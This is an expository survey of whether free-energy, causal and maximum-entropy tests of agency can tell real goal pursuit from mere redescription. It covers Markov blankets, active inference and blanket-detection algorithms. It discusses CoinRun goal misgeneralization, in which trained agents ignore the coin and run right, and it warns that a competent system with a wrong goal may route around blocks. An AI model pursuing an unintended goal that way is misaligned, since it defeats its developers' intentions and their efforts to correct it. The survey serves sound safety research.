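# Free-energy, causal and maximum-entropy tests of agency: can they tell goal pursuit from redescription?

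## What a test of goal-directedness has to tell apart

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about some outcome. People attribute it to themselves and most animals with little controversy, but attributing it to thermostats, chess programs and neural networks is much more controversial. Goals can't be observed directly, so several groups of researchers have tried to replace these attributions with a formal test. Researchers in the free-energy tradition, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, look for a statistical boundary around a system and apparent inference and planning inside it. Those in the causal tradition test whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Those in the maximum-entropy tradition, which grew out of work on inferring rewards from behaviour, measure how well a goal predicts what the system does.

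All three tests have to deal with the fact that an observer can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. If a robot only twitches, for example, an observer can give a score of 1 to every history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The robot then formally counts as a perfect maximiser of that score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses a similar example when presenting the researcher Rohin Shah's case that maximising some score is no evidence of having a goal. The essay disputes the conclusions Shah draws from this argument, but it accepts that behaviour can be redescribed in this way.

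McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned the observation into a theorem. They attribute to a system beliefs about its environment and a goal, defined as an event whose probability of happening at least once the system maximises. Every system has at least one such reading. A system that acts at random is optimal for a goal that will be achieved whatever it does. If the system is deterministic, there is always a reading on which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because it "believes" that a single departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. They suspect that this sort of reading will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank one reading above another. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore casts doubt on whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents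 even in principle.

That doubt is strongest where the observer may choose any goal and any beliefs. If a test fixes the environment and restricts the goals, some systems will fail it. A test is useful only if some systems fail it, so every test needs a restriction of this kind. Much of the disagreement between the three traditions is about where to put it.

### Redescription

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the standard example of an empty goal, the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, and so does the lectern. But the prediction is worthless, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit.

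Redescription is assigning a goal that fits the behaviour already seen but rules out nothing that a goal-free description would allow. The lectern's supposed desire is an example, because "heavy furniture stays where people leave it" already rules out everything that the desire does. By contrast, suppose a cat has walked to the kitchen at six every evening. If it is after food, it should stop going there once it has seen its owner move the bowl to the hall. Assigning the cat this goal therefore rules out behaviour that "it walks to the kitchen at six" allows, and the next few evenings could show the assignment to be wrong.

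The definition depends on which goal-free descriptions a goal is compared with. A complete physical account of the cat would rule out as much as any goal could, so every goal seems to add nothing to it. Almost any goal looks informative when compared with a very crude description. Anyone who calls a goal a redescription therefore needs to specify a goal-free description that rules out as much as the goal does.

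### The intentional stance and its critics

Dennett's own answer rests on prediction. An observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, or from its design, as most people do with an alarm clock. The observer can also adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have given its situation, then which desires, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In chess, this strategy seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows dozens of legal moves to a handful worth considering. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

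Dennett denied that this leaves goals in the eye of the beholder, because how well the stance works is an objective matter even though we are free to adopt it or not. He imagined Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares and still miss something real: countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. On this view, a complete physical account of the cat is no reason to reject its goal.

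On the opposing view, a goal must be a real feature of the system, whether or not an observer finds it useful to describe the system as having one. Dennett compared the equivalent view of belief to asking whether a person has a particular virus. The best-known form of this view is representationalism, which holds that to believe or want something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that "probably the majority" of contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of representationalism about belief. It also notes that the choice of theory matters, because on some rival theories a simple reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) already counts as a believer, provided it responds to changes in its environment in ways that serve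 its goals.

A defender of the intentional stance can make a weaker claim than Dennett's. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) responds to the objection that talk of goals in AI systems is a mere heuristic by arguing that the usefulness of such talk, and perhaps its indispensability, is at least good evidence of real agency. This claim allows for a system that has no goal even though attributing one to it predicts its behavior well, which is the sort of case a realist worries about.

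Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepted Dennett's general approach but would attribute a goal only if it unifies episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. If that rule covers all its feeding, nothing supports the idea that it wants food. But if an animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different cues, "there was something it could do to get food" may be the only description that fits all the occasions. Bennett's condition comes close to solving the problem of redescription, because it requires the goal to do better than a specific goal-free rival, a rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement.

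Even when a goal passes the test, exactly what the goal is may remain unclear. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a margin, and conclude that any measure of goal-directedness captures only the fit between a formal model and a system. The problem in the tennis example is separate from redescription, because the player may well be pursuing something even if no fact settles exactly what it is.

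### The formal vocabulary

The tests share a small amount of mathematics, and a simple example adapted from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces most of it. A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor three squares long. Cheese lies at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can see which.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system turns its observations into actions. An example is "step towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2".

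A Markov decision process describes the world in which a policy acts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. In the mouse example, a state is the positions of the mouse and the cheese. If the floor is icy, an attempted step to the right might succeed three times in four and otherwise send the mouse left. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. When the system receives only a partial or noisy sign of the state, such as a smell, the process is "partially observable" (a POMDP).

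A utility function gives each outcome a score, and a goal is represented mathematically as a utility function to be made large. If cheese scores +1 and no cheese scores −1, the policy above has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on a dry floor. Scores of 10 and 0 would represent the same goal, because multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking of policies.

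Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

A mouse that steps left or right on a coin flip has entropy log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 has entropy 0.50, and one that always heads for the cheese has entropy 0.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution, s, stands in for another, r:

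$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s) = \sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{s(x)}.$$

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, explains the divergence in terms of surprise. Someone who expects s while events follow r is more surprised on average than someone who expects r, and the divergence is the difference. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. An observer who expects coin flips from the 0.8 mouse has an excess surprise of 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The order of the distributions matters, since the excess is 0.22 for an observer who expects the 0.8 mouse but meets a coin-flipper.

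A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Write S for the side the cheese is on, D for the mouse's decision and T for whether it gets the cheese. The arrows run from S to D, from S to T and from D to T, and the joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(s,d,t) = P(s)\,P(d\mid s)\,P(t\mid s,d).$$

The graph lets us distinguish observing a variable's value from intervening, which means setting a variable or mechanism from outside. In Levine's example, someone who sees smoke should raise their probability of fire, but need not if they have just switched on a smoke machine. An observer who sees the 0.8 mouse step right can infer that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.8. An experimenter who pushes the mouse to the right learns nothing about the cheese, so the probability stays at 0.5. Formally, the push deletes the factor P(d |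 s) and leaves the other two in place. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, wrote such an intervention as do(D = right).

Pearl also introduced the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. For a single variable in a causal graph, the blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts a neighbour to telephone. The blanket of "burglary" is the alarm and the earthquake. Once both are known, the telephone call adds no information about the burglary. The earthquake belongs in the blanket because, when the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Pearl's definition concerns probabilities in a model and doesn't require the blanket to be a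 physical boundary such as a skin or membrane.

### Five test cases

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock in a pipe that happens to be exactly the right size to block it. The paper calls the rock accidentally optimal because no other rock would better serve the goal of reducing the flow of water, but its effect on the flow played no part in giving it its shape.

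The thermostat is the oldest case in the debate. It switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough, and within its working range it corrects for open windows and cold nights. Levine points out that if its output were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would chill the room, triggering more cooling as the room got colder. But its designer would have built it differently for an air conditioner. Dennett was happy to attribute a few rudimentary beliefs to the thermostat, while Bennett wanted a criterion that would exclude it.

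A lookup table lists an action for every situation that can arise. The system finds the row for its situation and performs the action listed there, and nothing in the table represents the cheese as something to reach. Such tables grow fast because each possible sequence of inputs needs its own row. A table for a mouse that receives one of two smells at each of twenty steps needs more than a million rows.

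Another system, a planner, has a map of the maze, simulates possible routes and takes the shortest one to the cheese. In every situation the table covers, the planner picks the same action as the table. An engineer could have made the table by running the planner on every possible input and recording the results. The table and the planner are the same policy by the definition above, but they differ in their internal processes, their memory use, and perhaps their origins.

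The last case is an experimental result from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the coin was then placed at random, the trained networks still crossed the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the effect.

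Success rates alone would have hidden this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), whose company owns a proprietary remedy for the problem, took a policy trained in the same way and tested it on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, which collected it in 55.5%. In one level the trained policy kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

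Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the policy of interest here was trained without that variation, and it is a frozen policy, meaning that its parameters no longer change.

### Why it matters for trained networks

When the network goes right, it may be pursuing the goal of getting as far right as possible. Or it may be following a set of heuristics, such as "press right", "jump at a gap" and "jump when an enemy is close", which together carry it to the right in ordinary levels. The policy that kept jumping at the wall is consistent with both explanations. A level in which the only way right begins with a long detour to the left would distinguish the two, because a system that pursues the goal and can plan should take the detour, while one that follows the heuristics should get stuck.

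A wrong goal is more dangerous in a more capable system. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that loses its competence in a new situation can cause accidents, but one that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. An engineer who knows that a network runs on heuristics will look for the cues that trigger each one. If the network has a real goal, the cues matter less than the goal itself, and blocking one route to it may only lead the network to take another.

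Goals are harder to infer for a language model than for an animal. An observer can make safe assumptions about an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and use them to infer its beliefs from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody has a comparable list of drives for a language model, so an observer must infer both its goals and its beliefs from its actions alone. Many pairings of a goal with a set of beliefs will predict the same actions, and there may be no fact about which pairing the model really has.

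## The free-energy view: a boundary with inference behind it

Researchers in the free-energy tradition try to derive a system's beliefs from its physics, so that an observer needn't guess them from its actions. They start from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced as an account of the brain and later extended to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) give the version most relevant to agency in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They ask what properties a thing must have if it exists at all, and conclude that certain kinds of thing will look as if they infer the state of the world and act on those inferences.

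### From random motion to beliefs

The derivation begins with a state x that changes partly by rule and partly at random:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega.$$

Here x covers the thing and its surroundings, f gives the direction in which x tends to move from each state, and ω is Gaussian noise that varies smoothly over time. Friston and colleagues calculate the surprisal of each path, or history of x over a period of time. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so it is higher for less probable paths. The most probable path is the one x would follow if the noise were zero throughout. They call it the path of least action, after the corresponding idea in physics.

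They then sort the states into four groups. External states (η) belong to the surroundings and internal states (μ) to the inside of the thing, while sensory states (s) and active states (a) lie between the two. In a single cell, the surface of the membrane would be sensory, the protein filaments beneath it active, and the rest of the interior internal. The sorting has to respect a pattern of influence, in which the rate of change of each kind of state depends on only three of the four kinds, plus noise:

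| Kind of state | What its rate of change depends on |
|---|---|
| External (η) | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory (s) | External, sensory and active states |
| Active (a) | Internal, sensory and active states |
| Internal (μ) | Internal, sensory and active states |

External states can therefore directly affect only external and sensory states, and internal states can directly affect only active and internal states. Sensory and active states can affect all four kinds. Each kind of state has its own noise, which is independent of the noise in the others.

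Every influence between inside and outside therefore passes through the sensory states s and the active states a. Once an observer knows the full history of s and a, the history outside gives no further information about the history inside. These states are a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, except that the variables are whole histories.

The next step gets beliefs out of this independence. Each blanket path has a most probable internal path to go with it. Each blanket path also has a posterior, the probability distribution over external paths that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing that blanket path and nothing else. Suppose that different blanket paths always go with different most probable internal paths. Someone who knew the internal path could then work back to the blanket path, and from there to the posterior. In that sense the internal path encodes a belief about the outside:

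$$q_\mu(\eta) = p(\eta \mid s, a).$$

Friston and colleagues use "particle" for internal states and a blanket that satisfy this condition. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution, and the definition does not require the particle to be conscious or even alive.

Variational free energy compares the encoded belief q with a generative model, which in this case is the joint distribution p of everything inside and outside:

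$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(\eta) - \ln p(\eta, s, a, \mu)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s,a)\big) - \ln p(s,a,\mu).$$

The divergence is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal of the particle's own states. F equals the surprisal when the belief matches the posterior. F can also be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is the divergence of the belief from the model's prior over external states, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the particle's states. A third form, energy minus entropy, explains the name "free energy". In this form, minimising F means keeping the belief as spread out as possible while keeping the energy low.

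Friston and colleagues prove that the most probable internal path minimises F. They define q as the posterior, so the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal, which the most probable path minimises by definition. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and several of the same co-authors called the principle "(almost) tautological". They compared it to the principle of least action, which a physicist can use to simulate a particular throw of a ball but which doesn't teach anyone how to throw. Observations could show that the free energy principle's assumptions don't fit a particular class of systems, but they couldn't refute the principle as mathematics.

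### A thermometer that infers

Consider a thermometer, with single readings in place of whole paths. Let η be the difference between the room's temperature and its usual level, with variance 1. The bulb's temperature is b = η + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The column's height is μ = 3b + more noise.

The bulb is a Markov blanket between the column and the room. If the column's noise has variance 1 as well, the column's height and the room's temperature have a correlation of about 0.69, but to someone who already knows b the column reveals nothing more about the room. For Gaussian variables, as *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) explains, this independence shows up as a zero in the precision matrix, the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. For η, b and μ in that order, the matrix is

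$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 10 & -3\\ 0 & -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the zeros in the corners are the blanket.

The thermometer passes the inference step. Half of the variation in b comes from the room and half from noise, so the best estimate of η is b/2. The most probable column height for a given b is 3b, so a height of μ encodes an estimate of μ/6. If b is 2, the column most probably stands at 6 and encodes an estimate of 1. That belief has a complexity of 0.60 and an inaccuracy of 1.67, which add up to 2.27, the surprisal of a bulb reading of 2 (leaving out a constant for the column's own noise). If noise pushed the column up to 9, it would encode an estimate of 1.5 and the divergence would rise from zero to 0.25.

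But if the thermometer is moved to a room whose temperature has variance 4, the best estimate becomes 0.8b, so a column height of 6 encodes 1.6. The belief has changed although nothing about the thermometer has. A weather forecaster who moved to a new climate would make mistakes based on old expectations until they learned the new climate. The thermometer's belief is correct at once, because the definition sets it equal to the posterior. The statement "The column rises with the temperature of the bulb" rules out everything that the belief rules out, so by the standard that applied to Dennett's lectern, the belief is a redescription.

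### From inert particles to strange ones

On Friston and colleagues' account, the thermometer is not an agent but an inert particle, meaning one with no active states (if we ignore the light by which someone reads it). Nothing outside depends on the column, so nobody outside could tell whether it infers anything. Their own example of an inert particle is the interior of a black hole. They hold that claims about minds can only concern active particles, and that this restriction keeps the free-energy principle from implying that everything has a mind.

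To make the thermometer an active particle, an engineer could wire the column to a heater. The result is a thermostat.

A dissipative particle's states fluctuate at random, while a conservative particle's fluctuations are negligible. Friston and colleagues suggest that every large object may be conservative, because microscopic fluctuations average out. A conservative particle's sensory history determines what it does, and both its internal and active paths then minimise free energy. Action can't reduce complexity, so it can lower free energy only by improving accuracy, which means changing what the senses register until it fits the prediction. This combined account of perception and action is called active inference. The thermostat is a simple case, since it warms the room until the bulb reaches the predicted temperature. A conservative particle also looks as if it minimises expected free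 energy, a score that weighs the expected improbability of what the particle senses against expected information gain.

In a strange particle, the active states influence the internal states only through their sensory consequences. The particle's actions are therefore among the hidden causes of what it senses, and its internal states encode a belief about those actions as well as about the surroundings. In an ordinary conservative particle, actions affect the internal states directly, so its beliefs only have to cover the outside world. Friston and colleagues therefore credit only strange particles with apparent agency. Such a particle looks as if it infers what it is doing, and its active states then bring about the sensations that the inference predicts.

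A fish illustrates this. An onlooker sees it hunting for particles of food, but the formalism assigns the fish the belief that the water carries it to its food. A simulated arm works in a similar way. Its generative model contains a series of points that attract the finger in turn. The active states apply forces to the joints to cancel any mismatch between the predicted and sensed movement, and the arm writes something like a string of j's and a's.

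A thermostat's column responds to the temperature of the bulb and not to the position of the heater switch, so the switch affects the column only through the room. If the noise is negligible and each temperature history produces a different column history, the thermostat seems to meet the literal definition of a strange particle, the last category. Friston and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that the behaviour they describe can be "so elemental as to be trivial", and they attribute only a weak form of it to a thermostat. The wiring alone doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a fish, but the richness of the encoded beliefs and how far ahead they reach might.

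They also ask whether free-energy minimisation explains a particle's internal dynamics or merely describes them. They answer that nobody can measure those dynamics, because only the blanket is observable, so one can say only that it "looks as if" the interior infers what lies outside. They connect this with the complete class theorem from statistics, which they take to say that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. This result is closely related to the one by McGregor and colleagues, and it leaves open the same worry.

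Their reason for stopping at "looks as if" is weaker for a trained network than for a fish, because an engineer can read every number inside the network. If some of those numbers tracked an estimate of the coin's position, and later computations used that estimate, that would be evidence of inference that doesn't depend on the blanket argument.

### Blankets everywhere, or almost nowhere

Critics have raised opposite objections to the idea of a Markov blanket. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that it covers too few systems. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, restates their argument: the free-energy principle describes only things that have a Markov blanket, and some interesting systems have none, so the principle doesn't describe them. Their examples include things with shifting boundaries, such as candle flames.

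The objection was a serious one against earlier versions of the theory, which required a blanket at each moment. Suppose a cold draught passed through the room an hour ago. The bulb has since warmed up, but the wall outside the thermometer may still be cold, and the column inside it may still be low if it responds slowly. The bulb's present temperature then doesn't screen the column off from the wall, though its full history does. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) accept that a system with the right pattern of influences doesn't generally have a blanket at each moment once it has settled down, and they see moving from states to paths as the solution.

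Ramstead replies to Raja and colleagues that the second step is false. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel, and related work by Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions. The result applies to "soft" blankets, which let some influence leak through. Sakthivadivel's blanket index measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and it tends to zero as the system grows.

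This reply preserves the principle's scope but makes it a much worse test of agency. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is no evidence of agency. Beck and Ramstead hold that any blanket shows that one possible way of dividing the system exists "and nothing else". They point out that every microscopic element has a blanket at every instant, and that if blankets must stay fixed to the same matter, any segment of an unlit fuse counts as a thing.

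Requiring the system to minimise free energy as well excludes few candidates. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) lists systems that researchers have already modelled in this way, including the Earth's climate, networks of enzyme-catalysed reactions, and the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed. Defenders of the free-energy principle can accept the whole list because they offer the principle as a description of things in general, but the list is harder to accept for someone who wants to know whether a network has goals.

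### Is the blanket in the system or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that free-energy researchers gradually went from treating Pearl's blankets as features of a model to treating them as physical boundaries, without saying so. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary between an organism and its world a "Friston blanket".

The main example offered for the free-energy view is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift through a fluid and affect one another by short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces, though a third of them can exert no electrochemical force. The particles clump together. Friston built a graph of which particles affected which electrochemically, picked the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and used the graph to find their Markov blanket. In space, the blanket surrounds the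 eight particles like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the forces are short-range and the particles are densely packed. They also ask why the graph ignores the Newtonian forces, and point out that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different graph.

Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from the patient's brain or a doctor's hammer striking the tendon can activate the motor neurons in the spine. If the brain's command is the internal state, Pearl's recipe puts the hammer on the patient's blanket, because the hammer and the command both cause the spinal neurons to fire. The hammer then counts as one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because it puts a stranger who kicks the patient's leg on the blanket, as another cause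 of the leg's movement.

The position of the blanket depends on how finely someone chose to draw the graph. The hammer acts on the tendon, which stretches the muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, so a less crude graph would put the blanket somewhere inside the leg. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that there is always a closer cause, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. They conclude that the graph can't be used to determine where the patient ends.

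Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that both kinds are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number in the naturals and the reals but has different properties in each. He adds that the principle doesn't commit anyone to realism. A scientist can treat blankets as part of a useful model and judge the model by how well it accounts for the data.

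The second half of this answer is stronger, but it also concedes more. Bruineberg and colleagues had anticipated it and called the instrumentalist position "less problematic but also less interesting", since a useful modelling device can't show where a mind or an organism really stops. A model that accounts for the data better could still replace the blanket model. But if the blanket model fit best, that would only show that its division into inside and outside is a good one, not that anything inside has a goal.

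Among the other commentators, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum from blankets as mere tools to blankets as real boundaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that Friston blankets wouldn't achieve what their proponents want even if everyone accepted them. The most relevant to agency is *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), which holds that loose definitions of the blanket hide the difference between learning by observing and learning by intervening. A creature that learns from its own interventions has to represent its own boundary to work out which changes its actions caused. A test of agency could look for such a representation, which the thermometer lacks even though it has a blanket.

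### Gaps in the derivation

Some critics have challenged the mathematics. According to Bruineberg and colleagues' summary, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that papers on the principle had treated Markov blankets inconsistently over the years. In particular, a list of which variables influence which, like the one in Friston's simulation, doesn't by itself determine a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. Friston and colleagues partly conceded the point and added explicit constraints.

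*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) raised a different problem, again according to Bruineberg and colleagues. The theory described behaviour through averages over many possible histories, and under the assumptions the critics examined, free energy computed from these averages is uninformative about what an individual agent does. An animal that turns left on half of its runs and right on the other half illustrates the general worry, because its average path goes straight ahead, which it never does.

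The path-based version partly answers the complaint. It no longer assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, and for a conservative particle the path of least action is the path the particle actually takes. For a noisy particle, though, Friston and colleagues themselves suggest reading the path of least action as an average over repeated runs, so the complaint still applies, as it would to a network that chooses its actions partly at random.

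The step from internal paths to beliefs has a further gap, because it assumes that different blanket paths produce different internal paths. A thermostat whose interior has only two positions, on and off, fails this condition because many bulb temperatures correspond to the same position. For linear systems, Friston and colleagues cite a lemma that states when a suitable map exists. For nonlinear systems, they argue that many maps between spaces of paths have the required property, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it for any given system. Neural networks are nonlinear and routinely discard information about their inputs, so the assumption would need to be checked for each network.

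### Finding blankets in data

Most of this literature assumes a blanket and works out the consequences. Beck and Ramstead set out to find blankets in recordings of a system's parts. Since there are too many blankets to choose between without a further criterion, they added parsimony, a principle from outside the theory, under which the best division is the one that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

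Beck and Ramstead's algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as "object", "boundary" or "environment". It also fits a few hidden variables that summarise what the elements under each label are doing. The object's variables and the environment's variables can affect each other only through the boundary's. An element can change its label, which lets the method follow a wave or a flame as it passes through matter, but it can't go from object to environment without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead repeat the fit at least ten times and keep the run with the highest lower bound on the probability of the data.

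They tried it on four simulations. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along. An older method, which assumes a fixed blanket, always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, and the boundary appeared briefly at collisions. In its next most common solution, it labelled the still balls as the boundary, and the moving ball as the object on one side and the environment on the other.

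The burning fuse example bears directly on the objection about flames. After fitting 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the burning region as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. When a flame died out, the object disappeared. The object's internal variable tracked the heat released, but the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment. Some runs produced less sensible labels, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object, though these fitted the data less well.

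In the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that switches between two looping patterns, the algorithm labelled one loop "object", the other "environment" and the crossing between them "boundary". In a simulated cell that assembled itself from a soup of particles, the algorithm could identify up to eleven objects and found five, including early and late forms of both the membrane and the nucleus.

These results are good evidence that the blanket idea can handle things with moving boundaries. They give no evidence that it can pick out agents, since a flame gets the same labels as a cell, and Beck and Ramstead don't claim otherwise. The equations are also symmetrical between inside and outside, so they don't determine which is the agent, as the second solution for Newton's cradle shows. The current version of the algorithm assumes linear dynamics, and Beck and Ramstead warn against relying on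 it for prediction.

Their theory also classifies objects by the statistics of their boundaries, regardless of what happens inside. Two objects whose boundaries behave alike are of the same type and have the same policy. By that rule, a planner and a lookup table listing all the planner's actions are the same type of object. The classification therefore ignores whether there is inference behind the boundary, which is what free-energy researchers originally looked for.

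### Agency relative to a frame

An observer may have to choose more than the boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that the system doesn't determine. They start from a standard philosophical account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that each condition requires a choice by the observer.

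They borrow an example about the boundary from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. A Markov blanket is only one way to draw the line. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues said of their own method. Whether a goal is meaningful depends on some principle for excluding trivial goals, such as a broken thermostat's "goal" of always setting 20 degrees.

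The last condition, adaptation, matters most for a frozen policy. The policy adapts all the time if changing its actions in response to what it observes counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if the rule itself has to change, because that rule is fixed and gives the same response to the same input. Both readings are accurate, so an observer has to say which changes count.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say that they have no formal proof. The argument's weakest step is from "the observer has to choose" to "the choice is arbitrary", because some choices may be better than others for reasons unrelated to the observer's tastes. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to select a frame, and Beck and Ramstead's preference for the simplest overall account is a working example of a selection rule. Such a rule may still leave more than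 one frame to choose from, since Beck and Ramstead's algorithm found two sensible ways to divide a row of five balls.

Whether the *CoinRun* network has a belief about the coin, under the free-energy definition, can depend on where the observer draws the blanket. Abel and colleagues note that an observer can count all of a network's layers as part of the agent, or only the last few, so there is a choice to make even though it seems obvious that the screen image is sensory and the button presses are active. If the observer counts all the layers, and the early ones preserve nearly everything in the image, then the internal states determine a posterior over the coin's position. By the definition, the network then has a belief about a coin that it generally ignores. If the observer counts only the last few layers, and these respond in the same way to levels that differ only in where the coin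 is, then there is no belief about the coin, although the network and its behaviour are unchanged. With either choice, the definition doesn't show whether the network is trying to get to the right-hand end.

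## Stricter free-energy criteria: planning, preferred endpoints and depth of foresight

Many free-energy researchers require more of an agent than being a bounded system, so that things like thermometers don't qualify. Most of their added conditions concern planning, which means an agent has to predict where its possible actions would lead and choose between them on that basis. Variational free energy scores a belief about what is already happening and doesn't compare possible futures, so these researchers use expected free energy for planning.

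### Expected free energy

Expected free energy scores a course of action in advance, and lower scores are better. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give a formula whose main terms are

$$G(u)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ln P(o\mid c)]}_{\text{expected cost}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(s\mid o,u)\,\|\,Q(s\mid u))\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

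Here u is the course of action, s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the system will observe, and Q is the system's predictions. P(o | c) represents the system's preferences as a probability distribution, with higher probability on more preferred outcomes. The full formula has a second information term, for what the system would learn about how the world works. The system chooses u with probability proportional to e^(−G(u)).

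Suppose the mouse in the corridor can't see which end the cheese is at. Before setting off, it can wait in a warm spot or a cold one, and in either spot it will smell cheese from the left or from the right. The direction of the smell is random in the warm spot, because of a draught, and always correct in the cold spot. The mouse's preferred probabilities are 0.6 for being warm and 0.4 for being cold, each split evenly between left and right, so each warm observation gets 0.3 and each cold one 0.2.

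The expected cost is lower at the warm spot (−ln 0.3 = 1.20) than at the cold one (−ln 0.2 = 1.61). But at the cold spot the mouse learns where the cheese is, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69, while at the warm spot it learns nothing. Subtracting the gain from the cost gives scores of 1.20 for warm and 0.92 for cold. The mouse therefore chooses the cold spot with probability 0.57, compared with 0.40 if only cost counted.

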